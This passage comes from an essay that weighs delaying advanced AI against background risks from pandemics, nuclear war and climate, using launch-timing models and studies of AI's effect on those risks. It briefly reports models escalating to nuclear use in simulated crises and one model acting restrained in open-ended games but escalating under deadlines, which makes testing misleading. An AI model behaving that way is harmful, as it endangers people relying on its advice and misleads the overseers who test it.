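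The superforecasters' figures give him some support, since their estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens is about 300 times lower than Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe. There is also a statistical reason to expect some exaggeration, for AI as much as for pandemics, because people who compare many uncertain estimates and concentrate on the highest tend to pick ones that are too high.

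*Probing the Improbable*, which Ord wrote with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in 2010, gives part of a reply. It argues that a tiny probability is only as trustworthy as the reasoning behind it. Suppose a biologist calculates that a pathogen has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, then the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the biologist's figure. This is a good reason to distrust the participants who answered zero, but it doesn't justify Ord's 1 in 30. That would take evidence that an extinction-level pathogen is feasible and that somebody would release it.

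Defenders of higher estimates can also point out that extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, and that surviving natural diseases is weak evidence that humanity would survive diseases deliberately designed to be worse. Both points are fair, but a claim of permanent collapse still needs an explanation of how it would happen, and Ord says there is no solid one for nuclear war with present arsenals. Secrecy makes biological risk harder to judge. Publishing a convincing route to extinction could help someone follow it, so outsiders have to trust specialists whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Thorstad's criticism seems strongest against precise-looking figures for climate change and weakest as a reason to be confident that future biology will be safe.

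### Five years or fifty

When yearly rates are this low, the total risk is close to the rate multiplied by the number of years. Ord's figures imply about a 0.45% chance of a non-AI existential catastrophe in the next five years and a 4.4% chance in the next fifty. The experts' summed estimates in the table imply about a 0.1% chance of extinction over five years and 1% over fifty. The superforecasters' imply about 0.006% and 0.06%.

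Someone who expects advanced AI within five years therefore has little reason to speed it up to avoid the other risks. Bringing it forward from five years to three would avoid less than 0.2 percentage points of risk on Ord's figures, and far less on the superforecasters'. The argument for speed is stronger for someone who expects AI in fifty years, or who is considering a moratorium of that length, because a 4.4% risk is large enough to matter. All of these rates are below 0.22% a year, the rate at which the fast strategy became safer in the earlier invented example.

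The argument from short timelines assumes that the danger is spread fairly evenly over time. If the dangerous decade in the earlier example had already begun, the risk over five years would be about 2%. We would need strong evidence to conclude that the risk is so concentrated, but biology is advancing too quickly for anyone to rule it out. The argument also covers only the years before advanced AI arrives. If AI then failed to reduce the other risks, they would keep accumulating at the same rate or faster.

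Disasters short of extinction are much more likely than extinction in the next few years. The tournament experts' forecasts imply about a 0.8% chance that a non-AI catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity within five years, and the superforecasters' imply about 0.4%. Estimates from Williams and colleagues' nuclear experts imply about a 1.3% chance of a nuclear disaster with 10 million deaths over the same period. Governments trying to manage the arrival of advanced AI within five years would therefore have more reason to worry about a war that wrecked their agreements than about one that killed everyone.

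## How long it is worth waiting for safer AI

A low background rate of existential risk makes a long wait for AI less dangerous, but waiting is pointless unless it makes AI safer. Binder (2021) used a simple model to combine these two considerations into a condition for when to launch a superintelligence. Gan uses the same condition in his model of a frontier AI company, which covers the effects of safety research in more detail.

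### Binder's rule

Let *r* be the background rate and *p*(*t*) the probability that a superintelligence launched after *t* years is safe. Binder assumes that a safe system ends all other existential risks and an unsafe one kills everyone. Humanity therefore succeeds only if it survives until the launch and the system is safe. With a constant *r*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*rt*), so the chance of success is e^(−*rt*) × *p*(*t*).

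Delaying the launch of AI lowers the chance that humanity survives other risks until then, but raises the chance *p*(*t*) that the AI is safe. The chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of *r* a year, while the chance that AI is safe rises at a proportional rate of *p*′(*t*)/*p*(*t*), where *p*′(*t*) is the yearly increase in *p*(*t*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as *p*′(*t*)/*p*(*t*) is greater than *r*. For example, if a launch today has a 90% chance of going well and another year of research would raise that to 91%, the proportional gain is about 1.1%, so it is worth waiting the year if the background risk is lower than that.

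To find the best launch date, let *q* = 1 − *p* be the risk from AI, and suppose research removes a constant proportion *k* of the remaining risk each year. (Strictly, *k* is a continuous rate, so a *k* of 10% removes about 9.5% of the risk in twelve months.) The chance of safety then rises by *kq* a year, and waiting pays while *kq*/(1 − *q*) is greater than *r*. Rearranging gives the risk at which to launch:

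*q* = *r*/(*r* + *k*)

With a *k* of 10% and a background rate of 0.1%, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. If the AI risk starts at 10%, this means waiting about 23 years, which raises the chance of success from 90% to 96.7%. With a background rate of 1%, the threshold is about 9%. From the same starting risk, the best wait is then only about a year, and it raises the chance of success by less than 0.1 percentage points.

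The table gives the best wait for other values when the AI risk starts at 10%. The background rate is about 0.1% by Ord's estimates and about 0.001% by the superforecasters' summed estimates.

| Background rate | *k* = 1% | *k* = 10% | *k* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 461 years | 69 years | 17 years |
| 0.01% | 231 years | 46 years | 12 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 23 years | 8 years |
| 1% | None | 1 year | 3 years |

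The exact date matters less than these figures suggest. In the 23-year case, launching a decade too early or too late loses less than one percentage point, and waiting ten years gives about four-fifths of the benefit. If a 23-year agreement is politically impossible, a shorter one could still provide most of the modeled benefit.

However fast research goes, there is also a limit to how long it is worth waiting. If an immediate launch has a 90% chance of success and the background rate is 0.1% a year, the other risks alone would lower the chance of survival to 90% after about 105 years. Waiting longer would be worse than launching today, even if AI had become perfectly safe. At a background rate of 1% a year, the limit is about ten years. A permanent ban therefore can't be the best choice in this model, because with a constant background rate something else eventually kills everyone.

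Binder's condition can mislead if progress is uneven, because it compares launching now with launching slightly later. Suppose research achieves nothing for ten years and then a breakthrough cuts the AI risk from 10% to 2%. In each of those ten years, waiting one more year looks like a mistake. But if the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting the full ten years adds about one percentage point of background risk and reduces the AI risk by eight.

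### Changing the assumptions

The background rate may rise as dangerous technology spreads. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten years, the best wait falls from 23 years to about 14. That calculation assumes the rate would rise just as fast even if AI development halts. If AI progress is making the other dangers worse, a halt would prevent some of the increase, and the best wait would be longer than 14 years.

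A safe superintelligence might also remove only a share *f* of the other risks. Humanity would then face a rate of *r* before the launch and (1 − *f*)*r* afterwards, and its chance of surviving until a fixed date *T* would be *p*(*t*) × e^(−*rt*) × e^(−(1−*f*)*r*(*T*−*t*)). The part that depends on the launch date simplifies to *p*(*t*) × e^(−*frt*), which is Binder's original formula with *fr* in place of *r*. If safe AI removes half of the other risks, the best wait grows from 23 years to 30 at a background rate of 0.1%, and from one year to about seven at a rate of 1%. If it removes none of them, those risks are no reason to hurry.

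The model must use a fixed date here because the remaining risk would otherwise eventually kill everyone, whatever the launch date. But over any finite period, only the part of the background rate that AI can remove is a reason to launch sooner.

Safety research may run out of things to learn from existing systems. Suppose it lowers the risk from AI by a tenth each year for five years, from 10% to about 6%, and then slows down because the remaining problems appear only in more capable models. If the background risk from other causes is 0.1% a year, further waiting is worthwhile only if research still removes more than about 1.5% of the remaining AI risk each year. But developers could also build a slightly stronger system, study it, and stop again, rather than either launching a superintelligence or standing still. Gan accepts that later research could be more productive, but notes that saving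 a pause for later leaves earlier systems with less protection. If developers have already exceeded a limit on danger, a late pause also can't undo that.

So far, *r* has been a risk to humanity as a whole, but a government may care more about its own survival, and a nuclear war that destroyed one country would be far more likely than one that killed everyone. If a government puts its own yearly chance of destruction at 1%, then under Binder's rule it should launch when the AI risk has fallen to 9%, while the rest of the world would want it to wait until the risk fell to 1%. A tense rivalry could therefore cause a dangerous launch even if every government understood the risk and agreed on its size.

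Binder therefore also worried that publishing a safety technique might increase existential risk, by making AI safe enough to tempt a frightened government to launch it but not safe enough for humanity. In the simplest version of the model, publishing doesn't increase the risk, because the government would have launched anyway once the risk fell to 9%, and the technique only makes that happen sooner. Publishing does harm only if the extra years of waiting would have changed the outcome, perhaps because the rivalry eased or a more careful developer launched first. That is possible, but it is a weak reason to keep safety research secret.

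### What people give up by waiting

Binder's model counts only survival, so it can give an oddly long wait for a small gain. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If that is the risk of launching now, and we use the superforecasters' background rate of 0.0012% and a *k* of 10%, the best wait is about 35 years. Waiting that long would improve humanity's chance of survival by only a third of a percentage point, and many people would rather have the benefits of AI sooner.

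In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk the benefits of AI are worth. He first imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year people use it. On standard estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. As people get richer, they have more to lose from extinction and less to gain from further growth, so at some point they should stop using the AI.

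The stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. People should then use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. When γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit. People should then use the AI for only four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction for a 57% rise in consumption. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, people shouldn't use the AI at all, even when γ is 1. Jones says he made up both yearly risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

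His second model is closer to the launch of a superintelligence because all the risk comes at once. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. In the most extreme case, AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
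| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a γ of 2 or 3, the value of consumption has a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies little extinction risk. Longer lives justify a great deal of risk because this limit doesn't apply to them. A lower death rate reduces people's chance of dying, just as a lower extinction risk does. Bostrom's life-expectancy models favour early launches for a similar reason.

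In Jones's model, caring more about the future can make people either more or less cautious about AI. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption, giving later years more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because people born later would live longer too. But Jones compares using AI now with never using it, and assumes that without AI the death rate stays at 1% forever, so a high acceptable risk doesn't show that anyone should refuse to wait ten years for a safer system. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree.

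Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further and only then apply his cutoffs. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to let the decision-maker pause. Some of his first results were wrong because his program compared only nearby choices and didn't check longer pauses. When he corrected them in August 2025, pausing was best in some cases where the original table had shown no pause. The same error is possible in the ten-year breakthrough example, where checking only short pauses could miss a better long one.

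Besides waiting, people can spend money to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP annually. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile even without counting future generations, though the result depends on how effectively the spending reduces risk.

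In Binder's terms, effective spending raises *k*. With a starting AI risk of 10% and a background rate *r* of 0.1% a year, doubling *k* from 10% to 20% shortens the best wait from 23 years to 15 and cuts the total risk from 3.3% to 2.0%. Halving the background rate instead also cuts the total to 2.0%, but the best wait is then 30 years. The totals match because the best achievable chance of success depends only on the starting AI risk and the ratio of *r* to *k*. So for someone who wants AI's benefits as well as safety, faster safety research is worth more than an equal proportional reduction in the other risks.

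### Whether faster growth is safer

The strongest general argument against slowing technology comes from *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which assumes that each level of technology carries its own yearly risk. Total risk then depends on how long the world spends at each level. Faster progress shortens that time, so it lowers total risk if the world is heading towards safety, and changes nothing if catastrophe is certain anyway. Stopping forever at a level that carries some risk makes catastrophe certain. In the paper's example, the world is sent back to 1924, when the yearly risk may have been much lower. People would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would end in disaster.

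Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why the world might be heading towards safety. Rich people have less use for extra consumption and more to lose, so they will give up more of their income for protection. Risk could therefore rise while societies are poor and fall once they are rich, as some kinds of pollution have done, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1.

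They illustrate this with a simulation in which the yearly risk is 0.1% today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. Ten years of safety research might achieve much more. In Binder's example with a *k* of 10%, the first ten years of waiting lower the AI risk by more than six percentage points.

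The two results don't contradict each other, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a speed-up of all technology, including protective technology. They warn that their result doesn't apply to speeding up only some technologies. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Speeding up AI while alignment research continues at its old pace looks more like this example than like their main model.

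They also consider risks that come from the act of developing something new, such as the first launch of a superintelligence. The effect of speed on these risks depends on how the danger rises with the pace of development. If doubling the pace exactly doubles the yearly danger, total risk stays the same, because the dangerous period lasts half as long. If the danger more than doubles, going slower is safer. Even then, a government that responds well can make a faster pace safer if one safety measure protects against many experiments at once, as testing wastewater for pathogens does and protective equipment for individual laboratories does not.

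A good policy response is a strong assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work arguing that governments spend far too little on existential risk, even by the standards of people who care mainly about the near future. They accept that their results aren't an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because growth in their model makes the world safer partly through tighter regulation.

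In a revised version with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, takes this as a case against pausing and concludes that people have to outrun risk. That goes too far, because according to a passage it quotes from the paper, the safest growth rate can be finite if faster experimentation adds enough danger, though it stays above zero while the existing technology carries any risk. Such a rate could still be much slower than the current pace of AI. The paper is good evidence against stopping all technology forever, but most supporters of slower AI don't propose that.

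### How fast waiting makes AI safer

Gan says that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes, so the available values of *k* are judgements, and they differ widely. McAleese's steady reduction of one percentage point a year, starting from a 50% risk, implies a *k* of only about 2% in the first year. In an online debate about pausing AI, one participant guessed that a well-timed five-year pause would halve the risk, which implies about 14% a year. Another doubted that even a long delay would reduce the risk more than slightly.

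Gan's own estimate of how fast research reduces danger is the highest, and he bases it on figures from the AI Futures Project. This research group estimates a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at full speed, in about 18 months. It thinks a regime in which outside assessors cap each company's risk would cut that to about 40%. Gan treats the regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start. On that assumption, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger, or about 64% over a year. Under Binder's rule, with a 10% starting risk and a background rate of 0.1%, this would mean waiting only about four and a half years.

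That calculation derives a number for research from a judgement about regulation, as Gan acknowledges. The assessors might have lowered the risk by refusing to approve dangerous systems, which is different from learning how to make them safe. The figure also describes a period when companies have very capable models to study and use as research assistants, so it should not be applied to research done decades before anyone could build superintelligence.

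Gan's model shows why an early pause can be well worth taking. In his scenario, three-quarters of the danger from developing AI at full speed comes in the last three months, when the models are strongest. A year spent on safety at the beginning adds little danger and makes all later development safer. If computing power keeps growing during that year, the company can then develop AI at its original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving more for safety research. Even if research is only 69% as productive as in Gan's main estimate, this approach could cut the chance of catastrophe to 8%.

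In the model, giving safety research more computing power has diminishing returns. Raising safety's share of a company's computing power from 5% to 100% multiplies the rate of learning by less than three. Gan chose that relationship for illustration, but if it is roughly right, Jones's extra spending would raise *k* much less than proportionally.

The participants in the online debate also said how much a year's delay would have to reduce existential risk to be worthwhile. The one who expected a five-year pause to halve the risk would delay AI by a year to avoid about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk. That figure allowed for a chance of around 1% a year that a war, pandemic or similar shock would leave AI development under worse control. Counting only the people who would die during the delay, the same participant would accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.002 points. The one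 who doubted that delay would help much thought the common-sense figure was closer to 1 point than to 0.1. A third participant thought 0.01 points was closer to what society as a whole would endorse.

These exchange rates play nearly the same role as *r* in Binder's rule. If research removes 10% of the AI risk each year, someone who requires each year of delay to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points should stop waiting when the risk reaches about 1%. Someone who requires only 0.01 points should wait until it reaches about 0.1%, which takes another 23 years of research. Disagreements about the value of time can therefore matter as much as disagreements about nuclear war or pandemics.

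Still, *k* is the input that most often decides whether to wait at all. Waiting is worthwhile when *k* is greater than *r*(1 − *q*)/*q*. With Ord's figures (a 10% AI risk and a background rate of 0.09%), *k* must exceed about 0.8% a year. The threshold is about 0.6% with the tournament experts' figures and about 0.3% with the superforecasters'. These required rates of safety progress are close together, even though the background rates differ by a factor of about 75, because people who think the other risks are low tend to think the same of AI. The AI estimates cover the whole century, and a launch today would probably be more dangerous, which would lower the required *k*.

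If survival is the only goal, anyone who accepts any of these three sets of figures and expects research to remove at least 1% of the AI risk each year should favour some delay. To make a good case for launching immediately, someone would have to show that safety progress would be slower than that, that the other risks are much higher than these forecasters think, or that the benefits of earlier AI outweigh the lost safety. Waiting could also make AI more dangerous, for example if cheaper chips allowed careless groups to build it. In that case *k* would be negative, and delay would not be worthwhile however low the background rate was.

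Better measurements of *k* would help, but they are hard to get. Researchers can test whether new methods reduce how often a model deceives its testers. But that measures progress on known failures in today's models, and the risk that matters comes from unknown failures in later ones. Governments will probably have to set rules before they have a good measurement of *k*. Gan considers a government that wants to cap the monthly danger at about 1.6% for each of three companies and to delay no advance in AI by more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he estimates, no policy can meet both goals, and the government will have to accept either more danger or a longer delay.

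## Whether AI raises or lowers biological, nuclear and climate risk

The calculations so far have assumed that AI does not affect the background rate, whether that rate is fixed or rising. But scientists, armed forces and power companies already use AI, so it may change the rate long before anyone builds a superintelligence. If today's AI makes pandemics or nuclear war more likely, a pause that freezes AI at its present level would leave that added risk in place, whereas waiting is safer than the earlier figures suggest if AI reduces the risk.

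### Biology

Many fear that AI will give untrained people skills that used to take years in a laboratory. The best models already beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but someone who gets good answers from a model may still fail to carry out the experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, had almost no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a working laboratory and worked without instruction on tasks that together model the production of a virus, using one that doesn't cause disease. About half could search the internet but not use AI. The rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

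Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The people with AI had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five separate tasks, and more of them got through nearly every intermediate step. Across all the tasks combined, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

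So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the sequence. The trial would have needed roughly 400 people in each group, about five times as many as it had, for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13%. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. It didn't include trained people, who are better at telling a good answer from a bad one. The models used are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

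In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without would complete the sequence, much higher rates than the trial found in either group. But the trial did not rule out the ratio they predicted between the two rates, a little over two.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI and biological risk depends on similar judgements. Its experts put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, and thought this would rise to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of leading virologists on a troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, years before most of them expected it. The laboratory trial included o3, so if the experts were thinking mainly of novices, the trial is some evidence that a fivefold rise is too high. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory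 screening of DNA orders would together bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence of such a danger. By June 2026 Anthropic was more definite, saying in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged, however, that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

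Novices in the trial could use Opus 4, which seems to have given them modest help at best, though the plausible range extends to a good deal of help. The 2026 finding is more worrying because well-resourced attackers can hire people who already have the manual skills the novices lacked. But both companies were evaluating their own products, and outsiders can't easily check the results because publishing the full tests might help an attacker.

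Wider access could matter even if each person gains only a little. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon says that if AI let people everywhere make and release deadly pathogens, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. He is slightly less worried about governments, because they fear retaliation and can't easily protect their own populations from infection.

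AI also helps defenders, for example by speeding up the search for drugs and vaccines, but design is often a small part of the work. Moderna settled on its COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it in December. Cutting the design time to an hour would have saved only about two days. AI would help much more if it shortened clinical trials and manufacturing, but those also depend on factories, regulators and budgets. Attackers face physical obstacles as well, as the trial shows, but they need to succeed only once, whereas defenders have to get a vaccine to most of the population.

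Current AI therefore probably raises biological risk on balance, though nobody has measured well by how much. Safeguards may contain much of the increase while the most capable models are available only with safeguards in place, but they will do little once anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its filters.

### Nuclear forces and the time to decide

Nuclear deterrence works only if a country that suffers a nuclear attack can still strike back. Rodriguez, who interviewed Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for the 80,000 Hours podcast, lists three ways AI might take that ability away. It might help an attacker find and destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or make missile defences much better. Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, thinks a superintelligence could find the weapons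 with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The Institute for Law & AI is unsure, because arsenals might prove quite resistant.

Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat all three methods. A disarming strike has to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden weapon at nearly the same moment. It depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real enemy, so even a superintelligence couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success. If a hypothetical country has 200 separate weapons and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only about a 13% chance of destroying them all.

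The defender can make this harder with decoys and random movements, and can keep its command systems disconnected from outside networks. Even if a cyberattack disabled those systems, the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. An enemy can also counter missile defence by firing more missiles, using missiles that change course unpredictably, or delivering its bombs some other way.

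This is a strong argument that a first strike would not be reliable. It is less reassuring about the period while countries adapt, and Fearon accepts that countermeasures could create new dangers. For example, Russian concern about American missile defence seems to have contributed to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead and can travel long distances by itself. A government that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might also let more commanders fire them, or plan to launch at the first warning of an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch even if the fear was unjustified.

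AI could also leave leaders with less time to think by speeding up warfare and flooding them with data. On the night of 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm (World Economic Forum, 2018). He might have decided differently if he had had less time, or if an AI system had reported with high confidence that the attack was real. But a better system might have spotted the error before the siren sounded, so AI's effect on nuclear risk depends on how reliable the system is and whether its users know when to doubt it.

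Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that every nuclear power would stick to this. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker state that was losing ground might want something similar.

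The pledges also cover only part of the problem, because a president can make the final decision and still rely on AI to interpret radar data and predict what the enemy will do next. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders may trust these systems too much in a crisis, and that an adversary might manipulate them. They also think AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone than people to the emotions and misperceptions that lead to war.

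### Models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some idea of how current models handle nuclear crises. In the study, three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%, though a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. When one side took a nuclear step, the other reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose to make concessions or withdraw.

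Deadlines changed the results sharply. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost every one against the other models. When games had a deadline and restraint meant certain defeat, it escalated much further and won 75% of them. A military that tested such a model only in open-ended games would think it much safer than it is.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend one of a few fixed options in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or conflict. In those 76, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Each model recommended threats more often, in 8% to 22% of its answers. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea, which hasn't promised to keep humans in control, and about 10% when advising the United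 States.

The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The two studies' findings differ less than they seem to. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and both players chose a move each turn. If each choice had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, it would happen at least once in nearly half of the games. Payne's simulation also made one leader inclined to take risks and sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one to represent accidents. Both features make escalation more likely, whatever the models' own tendencies.

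Neither study put human officials through the same scenarios, so we can't tell whether the models would give worse advice than people do. Jensen and his co-authors say they need expert answers for comparison. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* places Payne's study among scores of similar projects, backed by millions of dollars in grants. Humans may well be more likely than AI to start a nuclear war, but they could do so on a model's advice. A model that gives different answers when someone repeats a question would be dangerous in a crisis where leaders have time to ask only once.

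### Climate

AI's direct effect on climate change is easier to estimate and seems small. The International Energy Agency (2025) estimated in *Energy and AI* that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use just under 3% by 2030. It expected their emissions to stay below 1.5% of the energy sector's total until 2035, even if AI spread faster than in its main forecast. Spending on data centres has grown rapidly since then, so these projections may be too low.

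The agency also estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by around 5% in 2035, for example by running power grids, factories and buildings more efficiently. That is more than three times the highest share of emissions it expected from data centres. But the savings depend on thousands of companies adopting the tools, while the data centres are already under construction. Some of the savings would also be lost if cheaper energy or transport led people to use more.

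Neither effect changes existential risk much. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at about 0.001% a year, so even a 5% change in that risk would be tiny compared with the biological figures. More advanced AI might have a much larger effect, perhaps by helping to develop cheap ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but an economic boom could raise energy use. Climate change is therefore a weak reason either to hurry AI or to delay it for a few years. A delay of several decades would matter more, because carbon dioxide accumulates.

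### Does the danger rise before it falls?

Perhaps AI makes the other risks worse until someone builds a safe superintelligence, which then reduces them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a similar curve for technology in general, in which risk rises and then falls as the economy grows, rather than as AI advances. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that less advanced AI makes the other risks worse, and they think developments within a decade could make the danger much worse.

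The biological evidence is consistent with AI raising risk, though the best experiment found only a modest and uncertain benefit for novices. The nuclear studies are also consistent with this, because models already seem good enough for officials to consult but too inconsistent to trust. Rendall and colleagues give a reason to expect this combination. AI's abilities improve unevenly, so a system short of superintelligence may miss things people grasp intuitively.

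Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon, expects a dangerous middle period for a different reason. She thinks the main problem is uncertainty before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) arrives, when states may misjudge what their rivals can do. If so, a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the uncertainty ending when AGI arrives. That seems doubtful, since governments would still struggle to judge what a rival's systems could do, and those systems would keep changing.

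There is no direct evidence for the second half of the hypothesis, because nobody has built a superintelligence. The argument for it is that a system much better than people at science could develop defences against any pathogen and find agreements that human diplomats had missed. This argument assumes that the system is safe and that whoever controls it wants to protect everyone.

Fearon gives a reason to expect the improvement to be slow. Even a brilliant design needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who want different things, while a dangerous design might need only one small group to act on it. The risk could therefore peak some years after superintelligence arrives, while the defences are still being produced.

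His nuclear argument weakens the second half further. If even a superintelligence can't build a perfect defence or carry out a reliable disarming strike, it can't end the danger of nuclear war by technical means. It would have to help governments trust one another enough to give up their weapons, or at least manage crises better. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, but governments would still have to want them. People who accept Fearon's reassurance about retaliatory forces should therefore be cautious about claiming that advanced AI will remove nuclear risk.

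New dangers may also replace the old ones. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list several catastrophic risks from AI that could occur at different stages, including long after AGI exists. In one, rapid advances cause a series of disruptions, each of which leaves society less able to cope with the next, until its systems collapse. A superintelligence might prevent such a collapse, but it could also cause one by speeding up change.

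AI could plausibly raise these risks, and some evidence supports this, while the idea that it could lower them is mainly a hope about what a safe system could do. This pattern fits biology best, because a very capable system might detect and treat new diseases faster than attackers could create them. It fits nuclear war less well and hardly applies to climate change.

### Pausing in the middle

If the hypothesis is right, a long pause could hold the world near the peak of danger. The table gives a rough estimate of how much this would matter. It applies the relative increases from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey to Ord's figure for engineered pandemics and leaves his other risks unchanged. The last column uses Binder's rule, assuming AI risk starts at 10% and falls by about a tenth each year.

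| Effect of AI on the risk from engineered pandemics | Yearly risk from all non-AI sources | Risk over a 20-year pause | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09% | 1.9% | 24 years |
| One-third higher, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.10% | 2.1% | 23 years |
| Five times as high | 0.23% | 4.5% | 15 years |

A fivefold increase would more than double the total risk over the pause and shorten the best wait by nine years. It would also make the fast strategy very slightly safer than the slow one in the earlier invented example, where the two were equal at about 0.22% a year. But even then the best wait is 15 years, much longer than the pauses AI companies have discussed. With safeguards, AI's effect on biology would hardly change the best wait.

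These figures are rough, because the survey covered epidemics with 100,000 deaths and the increase might be larger or smaller for an epidemic that threatened humanity's survival. The best waits would also be longer if a safe superintelligence ended only some of the other risks.

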